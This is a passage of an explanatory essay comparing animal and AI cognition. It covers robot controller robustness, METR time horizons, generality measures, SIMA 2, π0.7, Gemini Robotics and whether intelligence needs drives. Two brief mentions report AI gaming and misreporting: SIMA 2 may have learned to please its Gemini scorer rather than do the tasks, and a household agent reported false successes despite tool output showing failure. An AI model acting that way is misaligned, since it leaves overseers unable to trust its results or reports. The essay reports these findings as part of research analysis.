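| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 58.4% |

ΔWAM succeeded in 87.8% of all the altered tasks, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, an older controller. It did far better than OpenVLA-OFT when the starting position was new, but worse when the objects were in different places.

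*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an even more uneven result for one controller, which had the best score of any model tested on noisy images (88.1%) but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved. A controller's success with one kind of change is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed with another.

If a robot's camera never moves during training, the controller could learn to link positions in the image directly with movements of the arm. Moving the camera could then cause errors, which should not happen if the controller works out where the objects are. Animals' eyes move whenever their bodies do, so animals have to learn or inherit a way to compensate for the movement.

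Varied training can reduce the problem considerably. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a controller trained with the camera in its normal place succeeded on 91.1% of ordinary tasks but only 16.8% of those with a moved camera. Training it on pairs of images that showed the same situation from two positions raised its success rate with a moved camera to 87.2%. The CoinRun agents also improved when the coin's position varied during training. In both cases the researchers knew which change to prepare for, but a robot working outside a laboratory will meet some changes that nobody thought to include in its training.

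Some failures look more like habit than poor vision. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Xueyang Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates that had been above 90% fell to zero in some of these tests. Some controllers kept making the same grasping movement when an irrelevant object had replaced the one they were supposed to pick up. Dickinson's tests are designed to detect similar behaviour in rats, although the controllers may have failed to tell the objects apart.

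### Gulls, chicks and false eggs

Animals can fail just as badly when an experimenter makes certain changes to their surroundings. A herring gull that finds an egg on the rim of its nest will roll it back in. When Gerard Baerends and his colleagues offered gulls a choice of dummy eggs, the birds tended to prefer larger ones, including dummies bigger than any egg a gull could lay. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it produces a stronger response than the natural one. Preferring the larger egg presumably did no harm as long as all the eggs were real, so natural selection would not have favored an upper limit on the preference.

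In an animal version of the moved camera, the psychologist Eckhard Hess fitted young chicks in the 1950s with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The chicks pecked to the side of the food and were still missing by about the same distance days later. People who wear similar prisms usually correct their aim within minutes. A later experiment by P. J. Rossi found that newly hatched chicks can adapt somewhat, so Hess's result may partly reflect his method.

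In these cases, both animals and machines failed when conditions changed. The gull and the CoinRun agent each relied on a cue that had always gone with success and then no longer did. But the changes that caused the animals to fail are rare outside experiments. A gull will rarely find a giant egg on its nest, and chicks don't naturally wear prisms. Robots that work in homes, however, will often have to deal with moved objects and changes of lighting. Nobody has tested animals and robots on the same set of changes, so we can't give a figure for how much more robust an animal is.

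### Reliability over longer tasks

Language-model agents also become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. For an 80% success rate, it is about three hours.

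METR's method fits a curve in which the probability of success, p, depends on the task's length, t:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Taking h as exactly 16 hours, the figure of three hours at 80% gives a k of about 0.83. We can then work out the length for other success rates:

| Required success rate | Task length on this curve |
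|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrative, because they assume that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, where a few faulty tasks could make a large difference. They still show how much the answer depends on the required reliability. The 50% figure is suitable for an agent that may try again after each failure, but an agent that may not get another chance after a serious mistake needs something closer to 99%.

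METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview mainly shows that the model has reached the limit of the test. The task lengths are also based on how long people take, and the model may finish much sooner. Most of the tasks are software work on a computer that waits for the model's next command, so they provide little evidence of how reliably the model would act in changing surroundings.

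## Generality and the argument that no current system has a fox-like mind

Generality is the ability of one agent to handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Several specialised systems can succeed at many tasks between them without any of them being general. Suppose five systems each pass 90% of trials on a different task and 10% on each of the other four. The best score on every task would be 90%, but each system would average only 26%. A racing drone, a table-tennis robot and a Go program can each beat very good opponents, but none of them can do what the others do.

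In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Nobody can compute this score exactly, so a practical test has to use a list of tasks instead. The result depends heavily on the list, since GPT-6 Astra is far more general than a fox if the tasks are things people do on a computer, but far less general if they are things foxes do in a wood.

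*π0.7* (2026), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about its own model, adds a second requirement, that a true generalist should recombine its skills to solve new tasks as well as perform them all without extra training. Without this requirement, an agent that had memorised ten thousand separate tasks would count as general. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tests with tasks, places and bodies that were absent from an agent's training.

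### Games that an agent has not played before

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini that plays video games set in three-dimensional worlds. It sees the screen and works a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (*SIMA 2*, 2025) trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments. They then tested it on two games they had not trained it on, ASKA (a game about building a Viking village) and Minecraft. It completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task tested in Minecraft, while its predecessor completed two.

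People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks at their first attempt. The SIMA Team suggest that the agent is approaching the level of these beginners. But the agent's 26 out of 50 is the number of kinds of task it completed at least once from 15 different starting conditions, not the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeded only 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of completing a task at least once in 15 attempts. The SIMA Team also warn against reading too much into the comparison with people, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

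SIMA 2 still struggled with combat, including hunting deer in Valheim, a game it had trained on. The player has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer escapes, the player has to chase it and make split-second decisions. Few tests of a general agent come closer to what a fox does.

The agent can also practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another scores videos of its attempts, and the agent trains on the results. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. It eventually passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. The scores came from a Gemini model that the team had adjusted to match human preferences on a small set of examples, so the agent may have learned partly how to get high scores from that model rather than how to do the tasks. There is better evidence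 of progress from longer play, where an agent trained this way followed human instructions and built a shelter within an hour, which the original agent failed to do.

More recent evidence comes from general-purpose language models. GPT-6 Astra worked out most of the games in ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6.1 Sol did well at live browser games when it could write its own controllers. These games are mostly much smaller than Minecraft, but nobody rebuilt the models for each one.

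### Robots in new homes and new bodies

In 2025 Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though the company acknowledged that the model did not always succeed on the first try. Varied training seems to have been important. The company reported that π0.5 followed 86% of instructions on tests within the range of its training, while a version trained without data from robots in many other homes followed 66%.

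Its successor, π0.7, can control several kinds of robot. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, giving it sequences of three to six instructions, and it did significantly better than earlier models. They also had it fold shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although all its training data on folding laundry came from other robots, mostly small, light ones. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also folded shirts only with other robots, succeeded in 80.6% the first time they controlled these arms.

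In the training data, people controlling the small robot had often tilted its gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better. Practical reasoning requires, among other things, reaching the same goal by different means, but a network could also produce the new grip by blending movements it had learned with these arms on other tasks.

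Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 could depart from a routine in its training data, where robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, which tended to sort the items the usual way. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although it had trained only on moving food the other way. It needed pictures of the intended result, generated by another model, to succeed.

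π0.7 had more difficulty with completely new tasks. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the researchers then used these instructions to train a higher-level model that could guide the robot in the person's place. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from a public collection, so even this task was not wholly unfamiliar.

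Google DeepMind's robot models control a different range of bodies, including humanoids. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, from feet to fingertips. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists its success rates, some of which appear here:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
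| Apollo humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid with Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo humanoid with Sharpa hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo humanoid with Sharpa hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |

Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a smaller model in the same family can adapt to an entirely new robot body within hours, from fewer than 200 examples. Moving to a new body therefore still takes a small amount of rebuilding.

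*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer version in November, with success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Humanoids using it sorted car parts into trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, according to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. But Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The 96% figure comes from one repetitive job, so it is evidence of reliability rather than generality.

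### The argument

Some of these systems are therefore general to a degree. The case that none of them has a mind like a fox's has four premises:

1. A fox-like mind combines goal pursuit, planning, physical problem-solving, the reading of rivals and flexibility in one agent that acts in time.
2. The successes of machines in these areas belong to different systems, or depend on an interface that people have prepared.
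3. Joining these abilities in one agent is a further achievement.
4. A fox acts from its own needs, while machines pursue goals that people set for them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case using cats. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying urgently about controlling machines much smarter than people. Later that year he told the *Wall Street Journal* that cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan, and that the leading AI models had none of these.

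LeCun thinks the main reason is that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, or about 10^15 bytes in total. A large language model at the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, about 50 times less. But successive moments of vision are mostly alike, so they contain much less new information than their size suggests. People who are blind from birth learn how objects behave without any of this visual data.

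One reply cites LeCun's prediction, in a 2022 interview, that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Later language models answered such questions correctly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in 2023, arguing that the best language models were already general intelligences because they could do many kinds of task, including ones nobody had specifically trained them for.

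These replies undermine LeCun's broadest claims. The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line, for example, is evidence that a language model can plan. But LeCun's claim about the physical world is easier to defend when it concerns acting, such as clearing a table, rather than answering questions about one. The SIMA Team tried two ordinary Gemini models on the games in which SIMA 2 had trained. Despite the team's considerable work on the instructions, the models succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks.

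### How general foxes are

Red foxes live in tundra, farmland and city centres, and eat almost anything small enough to catch or carry, but a few specialised skills that work in all these places could explain this range. Foxes seldom solved the puzzle feeders in the British study, and nobody has given them most of the planning and reasoning tests that apes and crows have taken. Their reasons for acting may also be tied to particular contexts, as Hurley's account allows.

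The first premise therefore credits foxes with more than researchers have shown. We would be applying a double standard if we required a machine to pass a test of planning for future needs but assumed that a fox would pass.

The premise is much easier to defend if it concerns what a fox does rather than how it reasons. In one night, a fox may catch a vole, bury it, avoid a dominant neighbour, cross a road and find its way home, all with the same body and brain, whether it relies on reasoning, habit or inherited routines. A machine could meet this standard in an unfamiliar way, but it would have to handle the whole range itself, at the speed the situation required.

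### One model that passes several tests

A single system can now succeed at several of these tasks. GPT-5 did well at planning problems, at giving characters false beliefs and at outguessing opponents, without task-specific training in any of the experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on many of the rodent experiments in CheeseBench.

The claim about prepared interfaces is stronger. The planning problems arrived as text, the characters followed every instruction, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 waited for the player to act. Astra did far worse at games that did not wait. Robots' success also depends on how people describe the task. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* quotes one of π0.7's developers as saying that an early version of the air-fryer task succeeded 5% of the time, and 95% of the time after the team spent about half an hour rewording the explanation.

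Laboratory animals also have prepared interfaces, such as a lever within a rat's reach, and a bad interface can hide an ability. π0.7 may therefore have had the skill even when it scored 5%, but a person had to reword the problem before it scored 95%. A fox in a new territory has nobody to do this, so a system that needs such help cannot yet replace the fox, even if it has all the necessary skills.

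This dependence is shrinking. SIMA 2 plays games from the same screen image a person sees, and π0.7 works in rooms that nobody set up for it. But neither has shown that it can read rivals or plan far ahead as well as the best language models.

### Putting a planner in charge of a body

Someone might answer that joining these abilities is only a matter of engineering, since a language model can already give orders to a robot controller. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a robotics reasoning model that can coordinate tools and several machines. The model breaks a job into steps, and a second model controls the movements. According to Innovation Post, the reasoning model can also plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes pauses.

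Such a system can be one agent even though it has two models. A fox's brain also has parts that work at different speeds, and its spinal cord can correct a stumble without a decision from the brain. But the parts must share information. If the hand drops a cup, the planner must receive that information soon enough to change the plan.

Judging progress and success is one area where current systems are weak. The DeepMind reasoning model correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was much better at identifying when an action should stop, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of about a second. The household agent that Shaji and colleagues tested reported false successes even though its tools returned text showing whether each action had worked.

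Combining abilities in a single network also has drawbacks. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science, in relative terms. The SIMA Team consider these losses modest, and the losses are small compared with the improvement in its ability to act. But the team also had to use one of Gemini's smaller models and limit the agent's memory to keep it fast enough to play. A larger Gemini model could supervise the agent from time to time and supply a written summary of what had happened, which partly made up for the short memory.

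Errors also accumulate when a task needs several abilities in turn. If a hunt had five stages and an agent succeeded at each 90% of the time, with no second chances, it would complete 0.9^5, or 59%, of its hunts. An agent that notices its mistakes could do better, and one whose first error spoils everything after it would do worse. We therefore can't predict how well a combined system would do from separate scores for each ability.

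The obvious remedy is to test the abilities together. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) does this in part by giving the agent in the Animal-AI tasks a simulated four-legged body with eight joints. The agent has to learn to walk as well as find hidden food, and one extra level tests movement over rough ground. The tests include no rival that might steal the food. Adding one, and running the tests without pauses, would bring together most of what the first premise requires. Until a system passes such a test, the claim that combining the abilities is a further achievement seems right.

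### Needs of one's own

Chai and Railton point out that the idea of agency doesn't require people to set an artificial agent's goals. An agent with more built-in responses needs less thought to act, but it adapts less well when circumstances change. It can be unclear whether people set an agent's goals. In SIMA 2's practice sessions, a Gemini model invented the tasks, but people had told it to concentrate on skills that would help the agent advance in the game.

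The deeper dispute is whether intelligence requires needs. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that it does not. Animals have a drive to survive because natural selection favoured those that had it, and a machine can be intelligent without that history. On this view, a fox's hunger explains what it uses its intelligence for but is not part of that intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same implication, since it depends on how much reward an agent collects, not on where the reward comes from.

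The philosopher Hans Jonas took the opposite side in the 1960s. He argued that what an organism does always matters to it, because it exists only as long as it keeps taking in matter and energy. He thought that a machine steered by feedback, such as a torpedo, serves a purpose but has no purpose of its own. In 2024, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues connected this idea with intelligence. They argued that a computer program needs a well-defined problem, whereas an animal first has to pick out what is relevant from a world with no fixed list of options. They think an animal can do this because it has to keep itself alive.

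Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against Jaeger and colleagues' argument, because Astra worked out what mattered in games that came with no stated goal. But the designers had already limited the games to a small grid and a few keys, and had put a goal there to find. Far more could matter in a wood, so the results do not settle whether an agent without needs could cope there.

It is easier to say what a need does. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model in which an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. In a simplified version, an animal's drive is the sum of the squared distances between its present levels and their targets:

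D = (10 − food)² + (10 − water)²

The reward for an action is how much it reduces D. Suppose an animal's food level is 4 and its water level is 2. A meal that adds 3 to its food reduces the first term from 36 to 9, a reward of 27. A drink that adds 3 to its water reduces the second term from 64 to 25, a reward of 39, so the animal should drink first. If its food level were already 9, the same meal would overshoot the target and have a reward of −3.

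A program built on this rule would value food less after eating, as Dickinson's rats did, and would have to choose between competing needs. It would no longer need a person to tell it what to do next. People would still have chosen the targets, but a fox doesn't choose its needs either. Jonas could reply that nothing happens to the program when its food level reaches zero, unless a programmer decides that something should. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed narrowing this difference with robots that are made of soft, easily damaged materials and have to keep themselves in working order.

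Whether this matters for practical reasoning depends on what it means to want something. Suppose a want is any state that makes an agent prefer one outcome and change its actions when that outcome loses its value. Then a goal supplied by someone else can be a want, and the fourth premise describes a real difference that doesn't rule out practical reasoning in machines. But if only a being with something to lose can want anything, then current machines, however well they plan, have no practical reasoning of their own.
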